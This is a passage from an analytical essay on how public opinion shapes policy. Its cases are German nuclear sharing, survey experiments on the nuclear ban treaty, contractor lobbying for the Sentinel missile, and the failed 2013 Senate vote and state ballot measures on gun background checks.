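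The German government kept the bombs through all of these changes, but it made smaller concessions to supporters of the ban. It sent observers to the treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023, though not in 2025. A defender of German policy could argue that a government that had removed the bombs in 2019 would have faced an angry public three years later. This argument relies on Zaller's idea of latent opinion, and it is a reasonable defence for 2022. It is weaker now that the public seems to have turned against the American bombs again.

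### Four messages about the ban treaty

If German opinion can move this far in three years, a government may not need to obey a majority, because it can try to change people's minds. NATO has committed to "raising the nuclear IQ," by which it means persuading the public in its member countries of the value of deterrence. Researchers in the United States have tested how well such official arguments work.

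Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, ran an experiment with 1,219 American adults. In the group that read no message against the nuclear ban treaty, about 65 percent wanted the United States to join. Four other groups each read one message against it. Three of the messages each gave an argument that the American government makes against the treaty, and the fourth was a group cue, which described opposition in a social group rather than among officials. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis from the original data and found no serious errors.

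| Message | Content | Change in support for joining | Support that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 points | About 46% |
| Security | The United States needs nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 points | About 48% |
| Group cue | Members of a social group oppose the treaty | −10.4 points | About 55% |
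| Norms | The treaty would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 points | About 57% |

A single short message about verification or security turned a 65 percent majority into a minority. Each estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the true effect of the institutions message could be anywhere from about 10 to 28 points, and it is unclear whether that message works better than the security one. The effect of the norms message is borderline statistically significant.

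Democrats responded most to the institutions message and Republicans to the security message. Without any message, 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men supported joining the treaty. The security message cut women's support by almost 28 points and men's by less than 8. Daarstad and colleagues also reported that the norms message made men more favourable to the treaty, but that effect was 2.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size.

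None of the messages much changed how people felt about nuclear weapons in general. Most people who turned against the treaty still disliked the weapons, but had come to believe that the treaty would not work or would leave their country exposed. The freeze debate showed the same gap between supporting a goal and supporting a particular proposal, when Reagan's supporters endorsed a freeze on different terms.

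The experiment differs from a real campaign in two ways that probably make the messages look more persuasive than they would be. People answered immediately after reading, so the effect may fade, and no supporter of the treaty replied to the criticisms. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino did pair arguments for and against using nuclear weapons in a 2025 study, described in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. They found that an argument's power depends partly on whether people have already considered it. Almost any argument about the ban treaty would be new to most Americans, which suggests that the first side to reach them has an advantage. On the other hand, most participants read one message once, while a president can repeat his for months.

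### Arms control in five NATO countries

The same weakness may affect support for older and less ambitious agreements. *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, online July 2025, print March 2026) combined a survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland with an experiment on elite cues in the United States and Britain.

Arms control is technical, and most people know little about it. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) found limited knowledge in all five countries covered by an Ipsos survey of 5,002 people in September and October 2023. According to Smetana and colleagues, people make up for this by judging each treaty through a simple idea they already hold. They might think that agreements make war less likely, or that an adversary will always cheat. This gives their answers some consistency even when they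 know nothing about inspections or warhead limits.

Politicians and experts can also influence the public by connecting a treaty to one of these simple ideas, without explaining it in detail. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control* concludes that public opinion on arms control is elastic and open to elite cues that build on such ideas. This claim is narrower than the view that people simply follow their leaders. A cue should work best when it fits something the listener already believes, which is consistent with how Democrats and Republicans responded to different arguments about the ban treaty.

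Campaigners may lose support once someone prominent attacks their proposal. Support for the freeze survived Reagan's attacks, but millions of people debated and voted on it, so they heard the main arguments on both sides. The ban treaty has never had that much attention in the United States.

### Why officials and the public differ

The public supports the ban treaty more than governments do, but it is often more willing than officials to use nuclear weapons in a war. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, nearly 60 percent of Americans backed a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Officials are usually more cautious, although they might be expected to be more coldly strategic.

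In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) argues that this gap exists because most people rarely think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. They have therefore had little reason to work out the consequences of using one. When an interviewer describes a war and offers a nuclear strike as a way to save soldiers, they respond to the scenario as described. Officers and strategists have considered such cases before and are more likely to think about retaliation, allies and precedent.

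Logan tested this with parallel experiments on three samples: the American public before the war in Ukraine, the American public after it began, and American military officers and strategists, also after it began. The public was willing to support nuclear use, while the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or who considered the issue more important, answered more like the officers and strategists and were less likely to support a strike.

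This comparison within the public is the most useful part of the study, because informed civilians would have no reason to resemble officers if the gap came only from military training or professional loyalty. But Logan did not randomly assign people to know or care more about nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that learning about them changes people's minds. Those who choose to learn may have been more worried from the start.

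Peace Research Center Prague's *Research Article* also reports a substantial gap between elites and the public in support for both nuclear and chemical strikes. Public knowledge of nuclear policy is certainly thin. In a 2023 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey, only 40 percent of Americans considered themselves at least somewhat familiar with deterrence, the concept on which their country's nuclear policy rests.

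Limited attention and knowledge can also explain why the same public appears peaceful in one survey and warlike in another. A question about a treaty brings to mind the horror of nuclear war, while a question about soldiers under attack brings to mind the need to protect them. Both answers may be sincere, but an official who sees both polls can reasonably doubt that either shows what voters would want in a crisis, or accept in a treaty once its drawbacks became clear.

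### What officials do when they know the public's view

Officials who doubt the polls may still respond to them. A 2025 article in the European Journal of International Security reports an experiment that tested this. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?*, British members of parliament and American and British government employees read descriptions of three invented crises. The researchers varied how much public support for a nuclear strike each description mentioned.

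In the first crisis, Iran had carried out a chemical attack and the question was whether to use nuclear weapons first. Participants who read that the public favoured a strike were significantly more likely to endorse one, and more likely to think that their country's leaders would order it. In the second, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, and public support influenced British government officials but had no statistically significant effect on the American officials or the members of parliament. The third crisis involved India and Pakistan, and all the groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public strongly supported them.

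The difference between the first two crises may reflect how settled the participants' views were. Retaliation for a nuclear attack is the central purpose of deterrence, and officials probably have firm opinions about it whatever the public thinks. Whether to respond to a chemical attack with nuclear weapons is a much more open question, so public opinion has more room to matter. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the American and British officials' different reactions to North Korea don't fit it well.

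The researchers randomly assigned what participants read about public opinion and changed nothing else, so that description must have caused the difference in the Iranian case. Shared reactions by officials and the public to the same events can't explain it, though they might explain the results of Jacobs and Page's surveys. Officials therefore give some weight to what the public wants, even on one of the gravest decisions a government can make.

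Endorsing a strike in a questionnaire is much easier than ordering one, though, and participants did not have to consult an ally or win a vote. They were also told clearly what the public wanted. A German or Dutch minister deciding about American bombs has one poll in which the public wants to join the treaty, another in which it wants to join only with other countries, and a record of opinion that has reversed within three years. The minister also has to face the other NATO members, who have no reason to care what German or Dutch voters think. The experiment shows that public opinion can influence officials when it is clear and they are free to act on it, but European governments have seldom been in that position on nuclear sharing.

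## The Sentinel missile and the influence of defence contractors

The president, the Pentagon and Congress can decide to replace or retire the nuclear missiles on US soil without an ally's consent. Companies that could earn billions of dollars from the decision lobby them. If industry influence explains any weapons policy, it should explain this one.

Sentinel is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile that could reach Russia or China. The Air Force is developing it to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service in the early 1970s. About 400 Minuteman IIIs are ready to launch from silos in Colorado, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota and Wyoming. Together with submarines and bombers, they make up the nuclear triad.

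Defense News' *Majority of voters support ICBM replacement alternatives, new poll finds* (2021) reports that Northrop Grumman, the only bidder, won the development contract in September 2020, and that the programme will eventually include more than 650 missiles. Boeing had left the competition in 2019. The War Zone's *Majority Of Voters Don’t Want Billions Spent On New ICBMs* explains that Boeing thought Northrop had gained an unfair advantage by buying a maker of rocket motors.

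### The overrun and the review

Early estimates put the price of Sentinel at about $100 billion to acquire and $264 billion over its lifetime, until 2075. The Quincy Institute's *Inside the ICBM Lobby*, by William Hartung, a longtime critic of military spending, reports that the estimated cost has since risen by 81 percent and that the lifetime figure is now $315 billion. The Air Force's estimate for acquisition alone was $140 billion, according to a USA Today article in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *New interactive piece from USA Today*. If the estimate rose 81 percent to reach $140 billion, it started at about $77 billion. The earlier $100 billion figure was higher because it included expected inflation.

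The Nunn–McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress and review any weapons programme that goes far over budget. After an overrun as large as Sentinel's, the programme must end unless the defence secretary certifies that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would work. Sentinel's review began in early 2024, and the Pentagon certified the programme that July, even if paying for it meant taking money from other defence programmes. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said officials knew the costs but also "the risks of not modernizing our nuclear forces."

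The Pentagon withdrew Sentinel's Milestone B, the approval a programme needs for full development. In February 2026 the Air Force expected a new decision on that approval by the end of the year and the first missiles in the early 2030s, instead of 2029 (Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*).

Officials blame the overrun on construction, not the missile. The Air Force had planned to reuse the Minuteman silos but found many too old or too expensive to upgrade. It now intends to dig 450 new ones, up to 120 on land it would have to buy. It began another environmental review in October 2026 (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The programme had assembled an inert missile by September and plans a first test flight in 2027, according to Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead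 of 2027 initial flight testing*.

The $140 billion estimate dates from before the decision to dig new silos, and new figures were not ready when the Air Force last described the design (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). Work has continued without an updated estimate. Northrop Grumman broke ground on a new Sentinel facility in Utah in July 2026 (Singsit (2026), *New Northrop Grumman facility to boost USAF Sentinel ICBM programme*). Around the start of December, the Air Force gave Amentum an engineering order worth up to $5.24 billion across its ICBM programmes (Singsit (2026), *Amentum wins up to $5.24bn US Air Force ICBM support contract*).

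### A public without a settled view

No strong majority exists for or against Sentinel. Three polls between 2019 and 2021 asked American voters what to do about the land-based missiles, and a different option came first in each.

The earliest poll, the University of Maryland's *Survey on Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2019), gave people arguments on both sides before asking for their views. The second, in October 2020, was for the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has questioned the programme. Korda and White (2021) published its results in *Public Perspectives on the US Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Force*. The third came from the Mitchell Institute (2021), an aerospace research group that favours modernising all three parts of the triad.

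| Poll | Replace | Refurbish | Retire | Unsure, other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland, early 2019 | 32% | Not offered | 61% | 7% |
| Korda and White, October 2020 | 26% | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| Mitchell Institute, August 2021 | 54% | 23% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitchell Institute, after a photo of Chinese silos | 67% | 13% | 7% | 13% |

Support for replacing the missiles ranges from 26 to 67 percent, and support for retiring them from 5 to 61 percent. Differences in wording probably explain most of this variation. The Maryland survey left out refurbishment and included a statement that retiring the missiles would save $120 billion to $140 billion. Respondents in the 2020 poll read that awarding such a contract to a single company was "highly unusual" and that a lack of competition usually raises costs. The Mitchell Institute's respondents read that the missiles were all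 more than 50 years old and needed attention to work correctly.

Korda and White report that 60 percent of Americans support alternatives to the new missile, adding the 30 percent who chose refurbishment to the 30 percent who chose retirement. One could equally add refurbishment to replacement and report that 56 percent want to keep land-based missiles. The 60 percent agree on very little except that the Air Force should not build Sentinel, since the retirement group includes 10 percent who wanted to eliminate all American nuclear weapons.

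In the Maryland survey, 70 percent of respondents found the argument for retiring the missiles convincing, and 68 percent found the argument for keeping them convincing. At least 38 percent therefore found both convincing.

Only 7 to 18 percent of respondents in these polls had no opinion, but they had just read a description of the missiles, so the results don't show how many already knew the missiles existed. Other surveys suggest that many people know little about nuclear weapons. Only 77 percent of Americans said their own country has them in a July 2026 poll by YouGov (2026). In the 2023 survey by Smeltz and colleagues, 20 percent felt at least somewhat familiar with what the weapons cost, and 58 percent said they didn't know enough to judge whether nuclear weapons helped or harmed them personally.

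In a more recent survey, adding one sentence to a question about expanding the nuclear arsenal changed which side had more support. Verasight found in March 2026 that 28 percent of Americans supported expansion and 39 percent opposed it (*Expanding the U.S. nuclear arsenal faces more opposition than support*, 2026). When another version of the question in the same survey began with a sentence about China's growing arsenal, 40 percent were in favour and 32 percent against (*More Americans support expanding the nuclear arsenal than oppose it*, 2026). Peach's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* reports that when the University of Oklahoma asked about spending on new nuclear weapons in 2016, 2017 and 2022, the average answer was that it should stay about the same.

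Sentinel therefore isn't evidence that contractors defeated a majority, because there was no clear majority. The closest was in the 2020 poll, where 64 percent wanted to delay the programme for a review and refurbish the old missiles in the meantime, while 18 percent did not. Much of that has since happened. The Pentagon reviewed the programme, the first deployment slipped by several years, and the Minuteman III has to stay in service longer. A cost overrun and a budget law caused these changes, and there is no sign that anyone was responding to the poll.

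The Sentinel case can still show how companies protect a programme when most voters aren't paying attention. A legislator who backs the missile risks very few votes and may please a large employer.

### How contractors try to influence Congress

Lobbying is the contractors' largest political expense. The Quincy Institute counts $226 million in lobbying since 2018 by Northrop Grumman and its ten largest Sentinel subcontractors, which together employed 275 lobbyists in 2024. These totals may include lobbying unrelated to Sentinel, because the companies sell many other things to the government. General Dynamics, which had the most lobbyists at 72, also builds the submarines that compete with land-based missiles for funding. Northrop Grumman, which has the most to lose if Sentinel ends, had 31.

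The same companies gave $87 million to congressional candidates over four election cycles. About $3.8 million of it went to members of the two subcommittees that oversee nuclear forces. In 2024 Sentinel contractors gave to 92 of the 100 senators and 413 of the 435 House members, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine.

Most of the 275 lobbyists had held influential government jobs. Northrop Grumman's lobbyists included Bud Cramer, who spent 18 years in the House and sat on its defence appropriations subcommittee, and Cramer's former chief of staff. Jon Kyl, the senator who collected the votes that defeated the test ban treaty in 1999, also lobbied for the company after leaving the Senate. He later co-chaired a commission that Congress had set up to review nuclear strategy. In 2023 the commission called for building Sentinel quickly and studying whether each missile should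 carry several warheads. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked what its proposals would cost, Kyl said the commission had made no estimate.

According to the Quincy Institute, nine of the commission's 12 members had ties to the arms industry. Two worked at the Hudson Institute, a think tank that receives money from arms makers including Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin. Funded institutes can supply legislators with studies and expert witnesses, but the amount spent this way on any one weapon is hard to estimate because gifts to an institute rarely pay for work on a single weapon. Sentinel's critics also have sponsors. The Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that supports nuclear disarmament, paid for the 2020 poll.

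Contracts also give legislators a local reason to support the missile. Northrop Grumman said developing Sentinel would create about 10,000 jobs nationwide, and Utah's government has claimed up to 2,250 jobs there over 20 years. Outsiders cannot check the Utah figure because the company and the state have kept their subsidy agreement secret. The 10,000 jobs would be less than 0.01% of the American workforce, but they matter more in a small state.

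The senators with most at stake have formed the Senate ICBM Coalition. Its eight members come from Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, which have missile bases, and from Utah, where contractors do much of the work. In 2024 one of them, Jon Tester of Montana, chaired the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence budget. The group's clearest success is a provision in the defence bill for 2024 that bars the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 ICBMs, the number it already had deployed. Reducing the force below that number now requires a change in the law.

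The Quincy Institute estimates that the coalition's members have received $443,000 from Sentinel contractors since 2018, while Responsible Statecraft puts the total at more than $3 million over four election cycles. The estimates may differ because they counted different companies or donors. By the lower figure, the average was about $55,000 per senator. Mark Kelly of Arizona, who was not in the coalition but sat on the nuclear forces subcommittee, received $259,000, more than any coalition member. The companies seem to direct their money towards senators with power over the programme and spend less on those whose states already give them a reason to support it.

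### Does the money change votes?

The amounts show how hard contractors tried to influence Congress, but not whether they changed any decisions. In the summer of 2020, a large majority of the House Armed Services Committee rejected a proposal to move $1 billion from the missile to pandemic preparedness. The Federation of American Scientists maintains that contractors' lobbying usually helped to defeat such attempts. But companies lobby the committee whether or not it needs persuading. Since nearly every member of Congress takes money from these companies, researchers can't simply compare members who do with those who don't.

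Research on campaign contributions in general has found weaker effects than most critics expect. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, contributions had either no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. In the paper's own analysis, the apparent influence of money largely disappeared after controlling for stable differences between legislators, such as ideology.

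A second reason to doubt that gifts reliably buy contracts is how little the contractors spend. The Sentinel contractors spent $313 million on lobbying and campaign gifts over four election cycles. That sum covers all their business with the government, yet it is only about 0.2 percent of the estimated price of this one weapon. If gifts reliably bought contracts, companies should be willing to spend far more. Legal limits on contributions explain some of the restraint, but the law does not limit spending on lobbying.

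Evidence on local contracts supports the same conclusion. James Lindsay (1990) found in *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* that the general political outlook of members of Congress predicted their votes on nuclear weapons programmes much better than the economic benefits to their states or districts did. In his study of the Reagan buildup, Bartels controlled for defence income in the state and found that district opinion still predicted a representative's preferred budget.

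Money seems to buy access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Each request described the attendees, at random, as either local constituents or local donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they expected donors. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the word "donor" must have caused the difference, though the group was not a weapons company and the experiment did not measure votes.

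Clients also pay for personal connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracked lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by about 24 percent. Their knowledge and skill had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. This shows that clients believe access is valuable, and they may be right, but it doesn't show that access changes policy.

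Most of these studies look at meetings or votes, but a company may have more influence on the work legislators do between the two. *Buying Time*, by Richard Hall and Frank Wayman (1990), examined three House committees and found that contributions were linked to how hard members worked on a bill behind the scenes. None of the bills concerned defence. Still, a rule such as the 400-missile minimum needs a few determined legislators to draft and defend it, and most of their colleagues never vote on it separately. Contractors could easily influence that work without changing any recorded votes.

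### Other reasons to support the missile

Many of Sentinel's supporters agreed with the industry before it paid them anything. Kyl was organising senators against arms control years before he lobbied for Northrop Grumman. The company probably hired him partly for his views, and donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. Jacobs and Page's finding that officials' foreign policy views resemble those of business leaders may also reflect existing agreement rather than influence.

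Jobs are a more persuasive explanation for the position of senators from missile states, who would have reason to protect their bases even if no company gave them money. But jobs at the bases are more a reason to keep ICBMs than to build Sentinel. Cancelling only Sentinel would end the work of developing and building it, but the bases would stay open as long as the Minuteman III remained in service. Voters in these states may also be more flexible than their senators. In the 2020 poll, 48 percent of people in the five silo states supported phasing out the missiles if everyone who lost a job was guaranteed another job and income. However, that figure is based on about 200 people, and few voters would expect Congress to keep such a promise.

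Legislators may also accept the military argument. An enemy trying to disarm the United States would have to launch a massive attack on the American mainland to hit hundreds of separate silos. The land-based missiles are also insurance in case someone finds a way to track submarines. Dodge (2025), in an article that won a prize at a US Strategic Command symposium, adds that the Minuteman III is becoming harder to maintain. Opponents reply that submarine missiles are now just as accurate and much harder to destroy. They also argue that, because the silos are easy to find, a president who received a false warning might feel forced to launch the missiles before they were lost. William Perry, a former defence secretary, is among those who want to scrap the land-based missiles.

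Presidents of both parties have nevertheless supported replacement. Kathleen Hicks, Joe Biden's choice for deputy defence secretary, told senators in February 2021 that she was committed to all three parts of the nuclear triad. Campaign donations to members of Congress don't easily explain why successive administrations supported it too. Contractors influence the Pentagon in other ways, including by offering jobs to retiring officials, but the Air Force has its own reasons to want a new missile.

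### Programmes that contractors lost

Contractors have lost when the president and the Pentagon turned against them. General Electric and Rolls-Royce spent years developing a second engine for the F-35 fighter, which already had one from Pratt & Whitney. The Pentagon said it didn't need the second engine, but Congress kept paying for it. John Boehner, whose Ohio district was near a General Electric engine plant, supported the engine and became House speaker in 2011. The House still voted 233 to 198 that February to cut off the money, and the Pentagon cancelled the engine two months later.

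The F-22 fighter had even wider local support, with suppliers in more than 40 states, but in July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 against buying more after Barack Obama threatened a veto. Lockheed Martin, which made the F-22, had less reason to keep fighting for it because it was also the main builder of the F-35, which the Pentagon wanted more of. The industry had been divided over the second engine, which Pratt & Whitney lobbied against. Neither case therefore shows what would happen if a president tried to cancel a weapon that its makers could not replace.

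No president has tried this with Sentinel. Northrop Grumman, the missile-state senators, the Air Force and the White House have all wanted the same thing, so nobody can measure how much the company's money added. The money probably mattered least in the decision to have a new missile and most in details that few people outside Congress noticed, such as the legal minimum of 400 missiles.

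## Background checks for gun buyers

The American public had no settled view on Sentinel, but it has consistently supported background checks for gun buyers for more than a decade. Congress can require the checks without consulting an ally or an adversary, so foreign policy can't explain why it hasn't.

Federal law makes licensed gun dealers check each buyer against FBI records, to stop sales to felons and others who cannot legally own a gun. People who occasionally sell a gun from their own collection don't need a licence or have to run a check. Universal background checks would cover those sales too, usually by requiring the buyer and seller to go through a dealer. In a 2015 national survey by Matthew Miller, Lisa Hepburn and Deborah Azrael, 22 percent of people who had acquired a gun in the previous two years said they had done so without a check.

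More than 90 percent of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers in 2013, according to WHYY's *Toomey background check amendment fails in Senate*. Stanford Public Pulse's *Background Checks and Waiting Periods* reports 92 percent support among adults in June 2022 and among registered voters in October 2023. The lowest figure it found was 74 percent, for imposing the checks by executive order. It found no national survey questions from 2024 to 2026, but 81 percent of Arizona voters supported universal checks in March 2026 (OH Predictive Insights, *81% of Arizona Voters Support Universal Background Checks for Gun Purchases*, 2026). Pew surveys reported by Boise State Public Radio (2021) put support at about 72 percent among gun owners and 87 percent among everyone else.

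Americans are much more divided about gun laws in general. In *Majorities Favor Stricter Gun Laws, Assault Rifle Ban*, Brenan (2026) reports that only 56 percent want stricter laws on gun sales. In *Why the assault weapons debate isn’t going anywhere*, Burton and Radcliffe (2026) cite an October 2026 poll in which 49 percent of voters put stricter laws first and 46 percent the right to own guns. People like the particular plan more than the general goal, the reverse of the freeze debate, so opponents gain if they can turn a vote on background checks into a vote on gun control.

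### The Senate vote of April 2013

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Four months later the Senate voted on an amendment by Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Pat Toomey, a Republican from Pennsylvania. It would have required checks on sales at gun shows and over the internet but exempted private sales in person, according to The Washington Times (2013). The amendment therefore covered fewer sales than the polls, which asked about checks on "all gun buyers".

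On 17 April, 54 senators voted for the amendment and 46 against, but the Senate's leaders had agreed that it would need 60 votes to pass (The Washington Informer, 2013). Forty-eight Democrats, four Republicans and two independents voted in favour, and 41 Republicans and five Democrats voted against (ProPublica's roll call). One of the five Democrats was Harry Reid, the majority leader, who supported the amendment but switched his vote so that he could call it up again (Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal*, 2013). The others were Max Baucus of Montana, Mark Begich of Alaska, Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota and Mark Pryor of Arkansas (AlterNet, 2013).

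If all five had voted yes, the amendment would have had 59 votes, one fewer than it needed. If it had passed the Senate, it would have gone to a House with a Republican majority.

Polls also found majorities for the checks in states whose senators voted no. Bill Daley, a former chief of staff to Barack Obama, cited 94 percent support in North Dakota when he attacked Heitkamp's vote. Public Policy Polling, a firm that works mainly for Democrats, found about 60 percent support in Alaska and 70 percent or more in Arizona, Nevada and Ohio.

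The public's reaction to the vote was less one-sided. In a Pew survey taken within days, 47 percent said they were angry or disappointed and 39 percent relieved or very happy. When Gallup asked whether the Senate should have passed the measure, 65 percent said yes and 29 percent said no. Some people who favoured background checks evidently didn't mind seeing this bill fail, perhaps because by then they associated it with Obama or with gun control in general.

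The day after the vote, Brookings' *Defeat of Toomey-Manchin* (2013) suggested that opponents now had to hope voters would overlook their votes. Most of them faced little electoral risk, and no Republican senator lost a seat to a Democrat in 2014. Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who had voted no, lost in 2016 by about 1,000 votes after gun control groups campaigned against her. The issue could have decided so close a race, but Mark Kirk of Illinois, one of the four Republicans who had voted yes, lost the same night.

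Baucus, Pryor, Begich and Heitkamp voted no, but Republicans still won their seats. Baucus retired, Pryor and Begich lost in 2014, and Heitkamp lost in 2018. Three Democrats who had voted yes, Mark Udall, Kay Hagan and Mary Landrieu, also lost in 2014, a bad year for their party. Baucus, Pryor and Begich held seats that were up in 2014, which fits Bouton and colleagues' finding that Democrats moved towards the pro-gun side as elections approached. Heitkamp had nearly six years left in her term, so an approaching election can't explain her vote.

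### Who gives money and who votes on guns

The usual explanation for the amendment's defeat is intensity, meaning how strongly people hold a view. In January 2013 Pew asked Americans whether it was more important to control gun ownership or to protect gun rights, and they split almost evenly. Among those who put gun rights first, 23 percent had given money to an organisation that took a position on gun policy, compared with 5 percent of those who put gun control first. Forty-two percent of the gun rights side and 25 percent of the gun control side had given money or taken some other action, such as contacting an official or signing a petition.

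The gap in voting was smaller. In May 2013, 41 percent of people who put gun rights first told Pew that they would not vote for a candidate who disagreed with them on guns, even one they agreed with on most other issues. Among those who put gun control first, 31 percent said the same. Saying so to a pollster takes no effort, though, so the difference in donations is probably a better guide to what people do. In 2017, Pew found that 21 percent of gun owners and 12 percent of non-owners had at some point contacted an official about gun policy.

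These figures concern gun policy in general, so they don't explain why gun owners would punish a senator for supporting background checks if most owners support them too. This may be partly because many owners judge politicians by whether they are on gun owners' side, rather than by each proposal. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe traces that loyalty to the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest American gun owners' organisation.

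*The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners* (Lacombe, 2019) analyses nearly 80 years of editorials in the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman*, and letters about guns in four major newspapers. The editorials described gun owners as a distinct group of law-abiding, patriotic citizens and their opponents as a threat to that group. When a new gun law seemed likely, the editorials urged readers to write to their representatives. Opponents of gun control used much the same language in their letters to newspapers, while supporters seldom wrote as members of any group. The similarity doesn't prove that the NRA created this identity, because a magazine also reflects its readers. But the NRA also ran training courses and shooting clubs, which gave members a connection to it outside politics.

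The NRA used this language in 2013, objecting in a statement quoted by Clabough (2013) that the amendment would have criminalised some private transfers "between honest citizens." Senators' explanations could be just as general. Roger Wicker of Mississippi described his vote as part of a career spent defending the right to bear arms (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks*, 2013).

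The NRA also spent more than $50 million on the 2016 elections. But rich donors can match that spending more easily than they can build a membership that writes letters for decades. Gun control groups outspent the gun lobby in the 2018 congressional elections, and the Senate still didn't pass universal checks.

### From 86 percent in surveys to 50 percent at the ballot box

State ballot measures bypass Congress and its veto points, so an overwhelming majority should win them easily. In 2022, Nate Cohn of the New York Times compared the votes on four such measures with the support that surveys implied in each state.

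| Measure | Support implied by surveys | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2014 | 81% | 59% |
| California, 2016 (checks on ammunition buyers and other rules) | 91% | 63% |
| Nevada, 2016 | 86% | 50% |
| Maine, 2016 | 83% | 48% |

Maine's measure failed, and Nevada's passed with 50.4 percent. Oregon voters approved a broader gun measure in 2022 by 50.65 percent to 49.35, although a poll in October had found a 12-point lead. The NRA's lobbying arm cites results like these to argue that polls exaggerate support for gun control (NRA-ILA 2023).

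Jonathan Robinson, John Sides and Christopher Warshaw matched about 200 state ballot measures with estimates of opinion in the same states and found that very popular proposals did worse than surveys predicted, whether liberal or conservative. Requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion, a conservative proposal, fell short of predictions just as background checks did. The correlation between surveys and votes was between 0.6 and 0.7, so survey support accounts for somewhat under half of the variation in results. Robinson describes the findings in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*.

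This pattern is evidence against one simple explanation, that voters are more conservative than the adults surveyed. Morris (2021) points out in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* that such a difference could make surveys overstate support for liberal proposals but not for conservative ones.

*Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, 2023) reports an experiment with about 6,000 people on four policies, including background checks. One group read a standard survey question, another read a version stressing that the policy would change current law, and a third read ballot language. The researchers concluded that status quo bias probably explains some of the gap between polls and ballot results but not all of it, and the effect did not always go in the expected direction. Robinson told Grossmann that the people whose answers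 shifted were mostly unsure or only weakly in favour.

Ballot language may itself affect the vote. Nevada voters had to decide whether to amend "Chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes," in a question that continued for about 40 more words. Mellman, in *Polls vs. initiative results*, reports that support for one background check measure varied by 25 points across its legal drafts. He was the pollster for one of these campaigns, so he has inside knowledge but also a reason to defend the polls.

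Mellman also blames the opposing campaign. In Nevada, opponents claimed that lending a gun to your niece on a hunting trip would make you a criminal. The measure exempted such loans, but the attack still changed votes. The political scientist Arthur Lupia testified to Canadian legislators that support falls during almost all referendum campaigns (openparliament.ca). In Washington State, only 40.8 percent voted for a carbon tax in 2016. *Why American Voters Are Still Not Ready to Support Carbon Taxes* (ProMarket, 2019) describes a study of that vote, which found lower support among people who had lived through the state's campaigns than among people considering a hypothetical tax. A study of ballot measures from 2010 to 2024 found that each extra $1 million in opposition spending cut the odds of passage by about 8 to 10 percent (WashU's *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass*).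 That may overstate the money's effect, since opponents probably spend most where they think they can win.

Polls do predict some votes well. An article in The Fulcrum notes that 86 percent of Maine voters backed a ban on foreign spending in elections, close to the 79 percent who had supported one in a national survey. To reach 86 percent in Maine, a measure needs most of both parties' voters. The background check measures lost much of their Republican support once party leaders and gun groups opposed them. Mellman had warned his Nevada clients that they would be in trouble if people voted according to identity, because more than half the electorate were gun owners, Republicans or both. According to Robinson, Cohn found that the vote on Maine's gun measure tracked the presidential vote even more closely than the vote for Congress did.

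Senators may therefore have understood their voters better than the 2013 polls suggest. Nevada approved background checks by less than one point on the same day it voted for Hillary Clinton. The four Democrats who opposed the Senate amendment came from states that Obama had lost, where a similar measure could well have failed after a hard campaign. Three of Cohn's four measures still passed, so the majority for background checks is real, but a contested vote shrinks it to a size that few senators would fear.

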